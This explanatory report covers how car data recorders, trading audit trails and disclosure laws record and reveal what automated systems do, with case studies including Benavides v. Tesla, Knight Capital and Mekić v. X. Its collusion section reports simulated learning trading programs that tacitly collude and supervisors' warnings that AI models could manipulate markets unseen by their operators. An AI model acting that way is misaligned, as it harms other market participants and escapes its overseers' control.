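- **Requests to take over.** Each has a reason, such as a system failure, an unplanned event on the road or a driver who has stopped responding.
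- **Suppressed driver input.** The system may weaken or ignore what the driver does if it detects that the driver's action is about to cause a collision, and it must log having done so.
- **Emergencies.** The log includes the start and end of each emergency manoeuvre, collisions the car detected, severe failures, and any manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop because nobody took over.

Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and the log must preserve the order of events that happen within the same second. That order can decide a case in which a driver grabbed the wheel just as the car began to swerve. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version that was running.

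The regulation also prevents the car from driving itself when the DSSAD is not working. An operator of any automated system could copy this rule. The rule means that someone has to repair a broken log, whereas a crash recorder can fail without affecting the drive, and the owner may ignore the warning light.

The time of a log entry may also be off by a second, and the log need not record how hard the car braked or what its sensors detected. Investigators have to combine it with the crash recorder's data, which is why the log records when the crash recorder is triggered. More importantly, the log does not cover the lane-keeping correction described earlier, in which a driver is still supposed to be steering. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* describes the DSSAD as a device for automation at Levels 3 to 5, the upper levels of SAE International's scale, at which the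 system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise throughout.

Under Regulation 157, national law governs access to the data. A later UN text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, says the data should be retrievable through a publicly available standard and the vehicle's display should show when automated driving turned on and off. A driver accused of causing a crash could then check part of the record without the manufacturer's help, but a pedestrian still could not.

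China has separate standards for the two kinds of recorder. Its crash recorder standard, GB 39732-2020, sets a minimum of 5 seconds of data at two samples per second, according to comments from SAE International that NHTSA summarises. The standard for its counterpart to the DSSAD is GB 44497-2024, which covers data recording in automated driving and became mandatory in January 2026.

### Crash reports to the US regulator

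The United States has no equivalent of the DSSAD rule. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was in use. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025.

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. Software may hand control back moments before an impact, so without this window a manufacturer could say that the system was off when the car crashed. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement.

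What the manufacturer must report then depends on the level of automation:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | Within five days | Within five days |
| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| An airbag fired | Within five days | Within five days |
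| A vehicle towed away | No report for this alone | Within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly, in most cases |

The five days start when the manufacturer learns of the crash, even if only from a news story or an unproven claim in a lawsuit. The first version of the order allowed only one day for reporting serious crashes, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA institutes ADAS crash reporting* (2021). Fines for late or false reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The order runs for three years from April 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

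NHTSA publishes the reports, but manufacturers may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of what happened. These are the items an outsider would most want when judging the software. If NHTSA withholds all three, the public can still see that a certain model crashed with its automation system engaged, but learns little about why.

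The reports have other weaknesses as statistics. A manufacturer whose cars send it data will learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call, so a higher count may reflect better information rather than worse software. NHTSA also found that in earlier reports manufacturers had sometimes classed Level 2 systems as automated driving and vice versa. The order leaves out simpler systems. A manufacturer does not have to report a crash with a cyclist if lane keeping was the only system working, because steering assistance alone is Level 1.

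The crash recorder, the DSSAD and the report to NHTSA therefore cover different parts of the same crash:

| | US crash recorder | UN Regulation 157 log | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | A sharp change in speed, or an airbag firing | A change of control, an emergency or a failure | The manufacturer learns of a qualifying crash |
| Shows that automation was in control | Not required | Yes | Yes, from Level 2 up |
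| Shows speed and pedal use in detail | Yes | No | No |
| Identifies the software version | Not required | Yes | Yes, but the public may not see it |
| Who can read it | The owner, or others with consent or a court order | Depends on national law | Anyone, apart from confidential items |

### Who holds the data: *Benavides v. Tesla*

The US Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of a car's crash recorder data to the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need that person's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions such as anonymised safety research. The law protects drivers from insurers and police taking the data at will. It protects people outside the car much less, and it does not cover the other data that a modern car sends to its manufacturer.

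Both gaps mattered in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at about 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

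McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, while Autopilot continued to steer. The data that Part 563 requires would have shown that the car was moving fast and the accelerator was pressed, but not that Autopilot was on. From that record alone, the crash would have looked entirely like the driver's fault.

The car had recorded far more than that. Within minutes of the crash, it sent Tesla a file with video and data from its internal systems, then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it could not find this file. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs eventually hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found traces of the file in a copy of the Autopilot computer's memory. The traces also showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla. The company then found it on its own servers. Tesla said it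 had made mistakes but had not hidden the data on purpose.

The plaintiffs' experts used that data to reconstruct what Autopilot had been doing. They told the jury that it had kept steering up to the crash without warning McGee to take over, even though the car's map data marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. Tesla answered that McGee was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which he admitted, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

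On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict of roughly $243 million or order a new trial. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, though Tesla could still appeal to a higher court.

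The plaintiffs got the file because they had a lawsuit, the money for forensic experts and access to the car's computer. Most people injured by a car have none of these. If the computer had been scrapped after the crash, the plaintiffs might never have been able to show that Tesla had received anything. A regulator could reduce this dependence on luck by requiring cars to keep their own copy of the file after uploading it, and to store a receipt showing what they sent and when, so that investigators would know what to ask for.

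### Interventions that end without a crash

A crash recorder saves nothing about most software interventions, because they don't change the car's speed sharply enough to trigger it. The trigger requires a change of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, and even an emergency stop on a dry road slows a car by only about 5 km/h in that time. If software brakes hard for a shadow and the driver behind manages to stop, the recorder's buffer overwrites the data within seconds.

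Some collisions also slow the car too little to trigger a recording. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2.4 km/h. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, suggested that automatic emergency braking also trigger a recording. NHTSA declined to consider this in the 2024 rule, again because it was outside the rule's scope.

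Without such records, regulators have to rely on complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after 354 owners reported that their cars had braked for no apparent reason. The agency knew of no crashes. The owners complained because braking like this is easy to notice at motorway speed. A series of slight steering corrections towards the edge of a cycle lane would probably produce no complaints, even if it were more dangerous.

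A DSSAD does better here because it logs emergency manoeuvres whether or not the car hits anything. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a European Commission proposal from November 2025 to record near misses using a trigger based on time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed course. The threshold would have to be strict enough to keep ordinary city traffic from filling the memory, but sensitive enough to record more than crashes.

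It makes more sense to count frequent, minor corrections than to record each one in detail. A car could store how often lane keeping acted each month, how strongly, and how often the driver resisted. An unusual pattern after a software change would then stand out across thousands of cars, and the manufacturer would not need a detailed history of where each person drove.

### When an update changes the car

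Manufacturers can now send a car new software overnight that changes how it drives. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a setting in its "Full Self-Driving" software that let cars roll slowly through some stop signs. In early 2022, under pressure from NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles and removed the setting with another remote update. The same car could therefore have responded differently to the same stop sign in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

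A crash recorder that meets Part 563 need not store the software version. An investigator who tests the car a month after a crash may be testing different software from what was running at the time, so a test that finds no fault would prove little. Regulation 157 avoids this problem by requiring the version to be identifiable for every entry. In countries that apply UN Regulation 156, on software updates, manufacturers must also document what each update changes and which vehicles it is for.

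A version number identifies a program but does not show what it does. Volkswagen's emissions software, for example, ran under ordinary version numbers while it behaved differently in tests than on the road. The manufacturer should therefore keep a working copy of every version it releases, along with the settings active in each car. An investigator could then replay the recorded drive on the software the car was running and compare the result with that of the previous version.

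## Recording what trading software did

Stock markets keep a much fuller record of what their software does than the car industry does. A car's crash recorder saves data from the seconds around an impact, but US brokers and exchanges must report every step in the life of almost every order, including orders that software cancels before anyone can trade with them. One reason is that investors cannot see how software handles their orders. Another is that trading programs react to one another so quickly that a fault at one firm can change prices for everybody within minutes.

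### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The fall erased nearly $1 trillion of market value in minutes, according to *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Brasher, 2025), a federal appeals court ruling on the database that regulators built afterwards.

The staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. A fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and resells within seconds, began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which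 raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size by the same company had taken more than five hours.

When the fall spread to individual shares, some sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from those just before the fall, so an investor whose shares sold at half price could not get the sale cancelled.

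Regulators were slow partly because they had no single record. Exchanges and brokers kept separate files in different formats, and combining them was laborious and prone to error. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that electronic blue sheets, the standard way to request data from brokers, cover only completed trades, which leaves out orders that were changed or cancelled.

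Cancelled orders became important in April 2015, when US authorities charged the London trader Navinder Sarao with *spoofing*, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. He had used a program to do this on the day of the crash, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. The regulators' 2010 explanation had not mentioned him, and researchers still disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

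### What the audit trail records

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail less than three weeks after the crash and adopted the rule for it in 2012. The exchanges did not report it complete until July 2024.

For the fifty shares, the record starts when the broker reports receiving the order and its terms. The broker then reports sending the order to a trading firm, and that firm reports receiving it. Whoever changes, cancels, passes on or executes the order reports that too. Each firm uses its own order number, so the company running the database matches the numbers at every handover and gives the chain a single identifier.

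Both the sender and the receiver report a handover, so a missing or false report from one will not match the other's. Some trading firms want to stop reporting the orders they send to exchanges, because the exchanges report them too. That would save money, but investigators would lose a check on whether each firm's log is complete.

The database also includes the best publicly quoted prices, which are at least some of the alternatives the broker's software had. A regulator can compare what the man paid with the best quote at that moment, but cannot tell from the database whether another trading firm would have beaten that quote.

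The data arrive on a fixed schedule:

| Deadline (8 a.m. Eastern Time) | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 1 day after the trade | Firms report their events |
| 2 days | Regulators can read the raw data |
| 3 days | Firms send in corrections |
| 6 days | Regulators can read the corrected and linked data |

If a crash like the one in 2010 happened again, regulators would have most of the share data within a week, although analysing it could still take months. The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, where the 2010 crash began.

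Only authorised staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, may read the trail, so investors cannot look up their own orders in it. A separate SEC rule lets customers ask their broker where it sent their orders during the past six months. The man could therefore learn which trading firm got his, but only if he thought to ask.

The trail no longer contains customers' names. The broker turns a customer's tax number into a code, and an isolated part of the system turns that code into a second one. Regulators can use the second code to follow one person's trading across several brokers, but they must ask a broker to learn who the person is. Other operators could copy this arrangement, which lets auditors find patterns without showing names to everyone who reads the log.

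### What it costs, and what regulators have cut

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to handle about 14.6 trillion records a year and cost about $55.8 million to run. In 2024 it took in 154 trillion events, and the first budget for 2025 was $248 million. Much of the growth came from options, where software constantly updates its quotes. SEC staff calculated that the typical number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

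In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that split the cost of the consolidated audit trail between brokers and exchanges but let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. A federal appeals court struck down the formula in July 2025. The court found that the SEC had not justified letting brokers bear the entire cost and had relied on an outdated economic analysis. Building the trail had cost $518 million by the end of 2022, about eight times the SEC's highest estimate. The court did not decide whether the trail itself is lawful.

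A new formula, approved in March 2026, charges a third each to the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. It bars exchanges from creating a fee to pass their third directly to brokers, and brokers stop paying in March 2028. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities returned to the same court to challenge the formula. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, supported them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

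The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Miami International Securities Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) puts the fee on a single trade at $0.000001 per share from May to December 2026, or five thousandths of a cent for the fifty shares. The fee does not include what brokers spend on their own reporting systems.

The SEC has also reduced how much data the trail holds. It stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans in February 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the customer details already collected. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), from 27 March, approved further cuts that the exchanges expect will save $55 million to $73 million a year. The exchanges may now delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other data after three years. Earlier savings had brought the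 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

Removing the names makes the trail safer and barely hinders investigators, who can still get them from brokers. The three-year limit is harder to defend, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a fine, and the charges against Sarao came almost five years after the crash. If nobody suspects a manipulation scheme for three years, the best evidence of it could now be gone before an investigation starts.

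On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the trail from the exchanges and paying for it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same data, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). Supporters argue that an agency that must defend the budget before Congress will control costs better than a committee of exchanges. The American Securities Association welcomed the plan, but its president called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of government surveillance as well as hackers. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

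### The European rules

In the European Union, exchanges and trading firms keep the records of orders, and national regulators request them. There is no single database. The main law is MiFID II, which has governed algorithmic trading since January 2018.

Unlike most car recorders, European trading records show whether a person or a program made a decision. An exchange's order records must include one code for the person or algorithm that decided to invest and another for the person or algorithm that carried out the order. High-frequency traders must keep time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations, for five years.

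MiFID II and its detailed rules also set duties for any firm that trades by algorithm:

- **Testing.** The firm must test an algorithm before using it or substantially changing it, in an environment separate from the live market. It must then introduce the algorithm cautiously, with preset limits on matters such as the number of orders and the size of positions.
- **Monitoring.** Staff must watch trading in real time, and the system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.
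- **Stopping.** The firm must be able to cancel any or all of its open orders at once, on every exchange it uses. It must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or desk sent each order.
- **Yearly self-assessment.** The firm's risk managers must review its algorithms and controls every year and write a report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the regulator can ask to see it.

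These duties apply when software decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. MiFID II's algorithmic-trading rules exclude software that only chooses where to send an order. If a program did only that for the fifty shares, the broker would still have to seek the best result for the customer.

### Why clocks matter

An investigator often needs to know which of two firms acted first. For example, a trading firm that bought shares just before a large customer order reached another broker may have been lucky. If it bought just afterwards, someone may have leaked the order.

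US rules allow much larger clock errors than the EU allows high-frequency traders. The US audit trail requires brokers' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, and the SEC's November proposal would keep that limit for most clocks, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports. Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by a second. In the EU, high-frequency traders' clocks must be accurate to within a tenth of a millisecond (100 microseconds). A 2025 regulation replaced the EU's 2017 clock rules but kept that limit.

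Suppose firm A's log puts its order at exactly 10:00:00, and firm B's log puts its own order 10 milliseconds later. Each clock may run fast or slow, so two clocks that both comply can disagree by twice the tolerance:

| | Tolerance of 50 milliseconds | Tolerance of 100 microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between the two clocks | 100 milliseconds | 0.2 milliseconds |
| What could really have happened | Anything from B acting 90 milliseconds before A to B acting 110 milliseconds after A | B acted between 9.8 and 10.2 milliseconds after A |
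| Can the investigator tell who was first? | No | Yes |

Investigators can sometimes settle the order of events without accurate clocks. A firm cannot receive an order before another firm has sent it, and if two orders reached the same exchange, the exchange stamped both with the same clock. The automated-driving log described earlier can use times to the nearest second because one device records all the events in sequence. Precise clocks matter when separate organisations each hold part of the evidence.

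### Knight Capital and the warnings nobody read

On 1 August 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital, then one of the largest US share-trading firms, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's order of October 2013 describes how it happened.

Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Over several days, a technician copied new code to the servers that sent out its orders but missed one of the eight, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 the firm had moved the code that counted the shares already bought or sold, and it did not retest Power Peg.

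When the market opened, the flag triggered Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg no longer received the count, so it kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete. Knight's software turned 212 small orders from retail customers into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at about 1,500 trades a second.

Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled" to a group of employees between about 8:01 that morning and 9:30, when the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

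After trading started, staff tried to find the cause while the system was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too. The screen showing the firm's positions had no automatic alerts, so someone had to watch it.

Knight's trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Someone who bought one of these shares that morning would have seen only an unusual price. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and a competitor took over the firm the following year.

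The EU's later rules address most of these failures by calling for staged introduction, alerts within seconds and a way to cancel all orders. Such controls still depend on people paying attention. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares in European markets before the trader cancelled the rest. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that a pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down. Two UK regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

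Too few people read the messages at Knight, and the trader at Citigroup received too many to read. An operator should therefore decide in advance which records require a response, who must respond, and what the system does if nobody responds. If a fault costs $10 million a minute, the system should stop automatically.

### When traders learn to collude

Orders that are each lawful can also cause harm in combination. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which trading programs learn by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, and earned higher profits as a result.

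A simplified example shows why traders earn more by buying fewer shares. Two traders know that a share is worth 90 cents more than its current price. Each share they buy pushes the price up by a tenth of a cent, and both pay the final price.

| | Shares bought | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 300 each | 60 cents | $90 each |
| Both hold back | 225 each | 45 cents | About $101 each |
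| Only one holds back | 225 and about 338 | 56 cents | About $76 and $114 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each could earn even more by not holding back while the other does. Human traders would normally need some understanding with each other to prevent this, and competition authorities look for such an understanding. The people trading with them lose money because the price closes only half the gap to the share's real value instead of two thirds.

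The simulated programs used a simple method called Q-learning. Each program kept a score for every action in every situation. It usually picked the action with the highest score but occasionally tried another at random. After each action, it adjusted that action's score according to the profit.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways in which this leads to collusion. When there is little random trading, the price reveals when someone has bought more than usual, and the programs learn to respond by trading aggressively for a while, which makes buying more than usual unprofitable. When there is a lot of random trading, the price reveals too little for that, but the programs still become too cautious because they all learn with the same bias. A program that tries an aggressive trade and happens to lose money gives that action a low score and rarely tries it again. They call the first mechanism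 "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

Real markets have more participants than the simulations, using different methods, and a newcomer could profit by competing with the cautious programs. The simulations show that collusion without an agreement is possible, but not that it is happening. The closest evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues. It found that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had probably adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

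An audit trail of every order such programs sent would not settle whether anyone had broken the law, because US law requires an agreement for price-fixing and an intention to cancel for spoofing. Investigators could show Sarao's intent because he had emailed programmers about what he wanted his software to do. Those emails were records *about* the system, in Chappidi and colleagues' terms, and the orders were records *from* it. A program that learned to collude by itself would leave no such emails.

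A regulator could learn more by testing the program. If the firm has saved each version with its training goal and settings, an examiner can run copies in a simulated market and force one to trade aggressively. If the others retaliate and later return to trading with restraint, they have learned the first kind of collusion. The second kind involves no retaliation, so the examiner would have to compare the programs' profits with what competing traders would earn in the same market. Neither test requires proof of intent, but the law would need to make the outcome itself a reason to act.

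### What supervisors have said

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI models could manipulate markets or collude without the knowledge or intention of the people in charge of them. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make stress more likely. FINRA said in its December 2025 annual oversight report that when an AI agent works through many steps, the firm may find it hard to trace or explain the result.

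New rules have come more slowly. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in software that steers investors' behaviour, such as prompts in a trading app. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring, but not trading, as a high-risk use, so its logging requirements for high-risk uses will not apply to trading algorithms.

Banks also have to consider guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that someone uses wrongly. For 15 years the US standard was guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued in 2011. It told banks to keep an inventory of their models, document how each one works, and have people who did not build a model test and challenge it. This applied to trading models as well as lending models. (Notices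 to refused borrowers come under separate laws.)

US regulators have since relaxed these expectations. In October 2025 the Comptroller's office told smaller banks that they did not have to validate every model each year. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. A bank that lets an agent trade must still follow the market rules on records and risk controls, but the new guidance does not cover how to validate the agent.

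## Telling people that an AI acted on them

The man who bought fifty shares won't ask where his broker sent his order unless someone tells him he has a reason to, and usually only the operator can. Operators and lawmakers therefore have to decide whom to tell about an unseen intervention, how soon, and in how much detail. People need enough detail to be able to object, but too much may show cheats how to get past the system.

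### Whom to tell, and when

The easiest option is to tell everyone in general terms, such as through a sentence in a car's manual or a sign on a shop door. The operator doesn't need to know whom its software affected, and people can read the notice before the software acts, while they can still choose another product. But people can't learn from the notice whether the software acted on them in particular.

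Telling people each time an AI acts on them is the only option that reaches someone who suspects nothing. To do this, the operator needs a log that connects each action to a person and a way to contact that person. Notifying people each time works badly for slight, frequent actions. A driver who got a message after every steering correction would soon dismiss the messages without reading them, as the Citigroup trader did with his pop-up.

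An operator that tells people about an AI's actions only when they ask avoids the clutter of routine notices and can give more detail to those who want it. But people have to suspect something before they will ask.

An operator can also disclose an AI's actions only to a regulator. This lets the operator share material it would never publish, such as its detection rules, but the affected people hear nothing unless the regulator acts.

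An operator can combine a short notice each time the AI acts on someone, details on request and a full record for the regulator. Experiments with slanted writing assistants showed that a notice may not cancel the AI's influence. A notice gives people grounds to object, but the operator still has to fix the system.

### Why a lender said no

US lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant what it decided. If it refuses, it must either give its main reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

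The lender's reasons must be specific. It may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the rule, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report, so that the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

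To get from a score to a reason, a lender can use a method from the commentary that compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 190 points and an applicant scores 150:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Payment history | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 45 | 5 |
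| Time in current job | 30 | 25 | None |

The lender would name high card balances first and payment history second. Ranking them is easy because each factor adds its own points. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. A high balance might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly matter for someone with a long one. Two reasonable ways of dividing the score among the factors can then produce different main reasons for the same decision.

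In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said that lenders could not lawfully use a model to refuse credit unless they could give specific and accurate reasons for the refusals. In 2023 the bureau added that lenders could not pick the closest reason on the official sample form if it was not the real one.

Such guidance is easier to undo than the law behind it. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act and in Regulation B, so it covers complex models with or without the guidance.

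Credit notices work partly because applicants already know the lender made a decision and lack only the reason. If the software never shows someone a cheaper loan, they don't apply for it and so get no notice.

### Statements of reasons for demotion

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts a post or account to give the user a *statement of reasons*, even for a demotion, which the user may not otherwise know about. The statement must describe the restriction and, where relevant, how long it lasts. It must also give the facts behind the restriction, disclose any use of automation, identify the law or platform rule that the post supposedly broke, and explain how to appeal.

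The platform must provide this statement by the day the restriction begins. Users then have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. That period starts only when the platform informs them, so a platform cannot let it expire by staying silent. Platforms also file copies in a public database, which is more useful to auditors than to the people concerned.

The duty has a large gap, because it applies only if the platform restricts something it considers illegal or against its terms for that reason. If the software ranked the tenants' notice low because it took the post for spam, the woman should get a statement. If it predicted that few people would click, she gets none, even if she loses just as many readers. Only the platform can tell which of the two happened. For ordinary ranking, the Act requires only a general notice listing the main factors the platform's software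 uses.

### The right to an explanation

The GDPR lets people ask for an explanation when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant an explanation of the particular decision or only a general description of the system. The EU's Court of Justice settled the question in February 2025, in a case against the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check.

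In their expert opinion on the right of access, *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) explain that the ruling requires the firm to say how its software reached the result for this person, clearly enough for a non-expert to contest it. The firm does not have to hand over the mathematical formula. If it is worried about revealing trade secrets, it can give the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on both sides.

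Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies that make chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. From December 2027, organisations that use the high-risk systems listed in the Act to make or support decisions about people must tell them so.

The Act also gives people a right to ask what part such a system played in a decision that seriously affects them. This right goes further than the GDPR because it includes decisions that a human made based on the software's output. But it depends on the same high-risk category, so it will have little effect before that date.

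### New York's price label

Since November 2025, New York has required most businesses that personalise prices to display a fixed sentence: "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." Each violation can cost up to $1,000. The National Retail Federation had sued, arguing that the state was forcing shops to make a misleading statement about prices that were often discounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

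Unlike a lender's letter, the price label reaches the shopper before she buys. But she doesn't learn which data the shop used or whether other people pay less, so she can't tell a discount from a surcharge. A shop could solve much of this by showing its standard price next to the personal one. If it has no standard price, it could show the median price customers paid that week.

### *Mekić v. X*

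Danny Mekić, a legal researcher and privacy campaigner in Amsterdam, spent two and a half years trying to get the records of a five-day restriction.

On 11 October 2023 he shared a Dutch news article on X, formerly Twitter, with a critical quotation. The article covered objections to an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse, and its headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's detection software flagged the post and restricted his account. X stopped suggesting his name when people tried to mention him, hid his posts from search results, and stopped showing them in the timelines of people who did not follow him.

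X did not tell the user about the restriction. According to the Amsterdam district court's data-protection order (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), he found out because other users said they could not find him. On 13 October he asked X for his data. X replied automatically that a specialist might get back to him "in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the post, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In November X referred him to its privacy policy. Its lawyers did not identify the post until January 2024, after he had gone to court.

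Mekić brought two cases and represented himself in both. In the data-protection case, X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the software's parameters. The judge rejected this on 4 July 2024, since no person had taken part in the decision to restrict him. The judge did not object to X limiting an account while it investigated a suspicion, but found that X should have told Mekić at that moment, when he could have contested the restriction. The judge gave X a month to provide his data, including his entries in Guano, its internal log of every action taken on an account. X would have to pay €4,000 for each day of delay.

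The same court ruled a day later in the other case, which concerned the Digital Services Act and his paid subscription (Court of Amsterdam, 2024). X said it could not be expected to send such notices given the number of posts it handles. The judge replied that the Act requires more of large platforms, and found that X had breached Article 17. Even X's lawyers, in their letter, did not describe the extent of the restriction or explain how to appeal.

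Mekić received $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the days when X restricted his account. The judge refused to declare formally that X had acted unlawfully, because by then Mekić knew the reasons for the restriction. A platform can apparently avoid such a declaration even if it explains itself only after a user sues.

The dispute continued after the court orders. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions* reports that in August 2024 X offered Mekić some of the data if he signed a confidentiality agreement. He refused. In March 2025 the court upheld the daily penalties, although he had said he would not collect them for the time being. X later released the log with large parts blacked out. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that he had received about 10% of the data X held on him by the time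 of the appeal ruling.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the judges read the full log and tested X's claims of secrecy section by section. X could not explain how showing Mekić his own content labels would help anyone evade its systems. The judges also rejected X's general claims about spam filters and advertising.

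They let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use those times to learn how fast X's systems react. Mekić would get the day of each action rather than the exact time. The Dutch law firm BarentsKrans notes that the €4,000 penalty remains in force.

The Dutch consumer and markets authority turned down Mekić's request for enforcement in March 2025. The state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that a pending civil case can count against the authority taking action, and that it was up to the parties to see that X obeyed the judgment.

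Mekić was lucky that his restriction was easy to detect. Leerssen (2024) points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* that anyone can check for removal from search by typing in a name, while demotion in a feed is much harder to prove.

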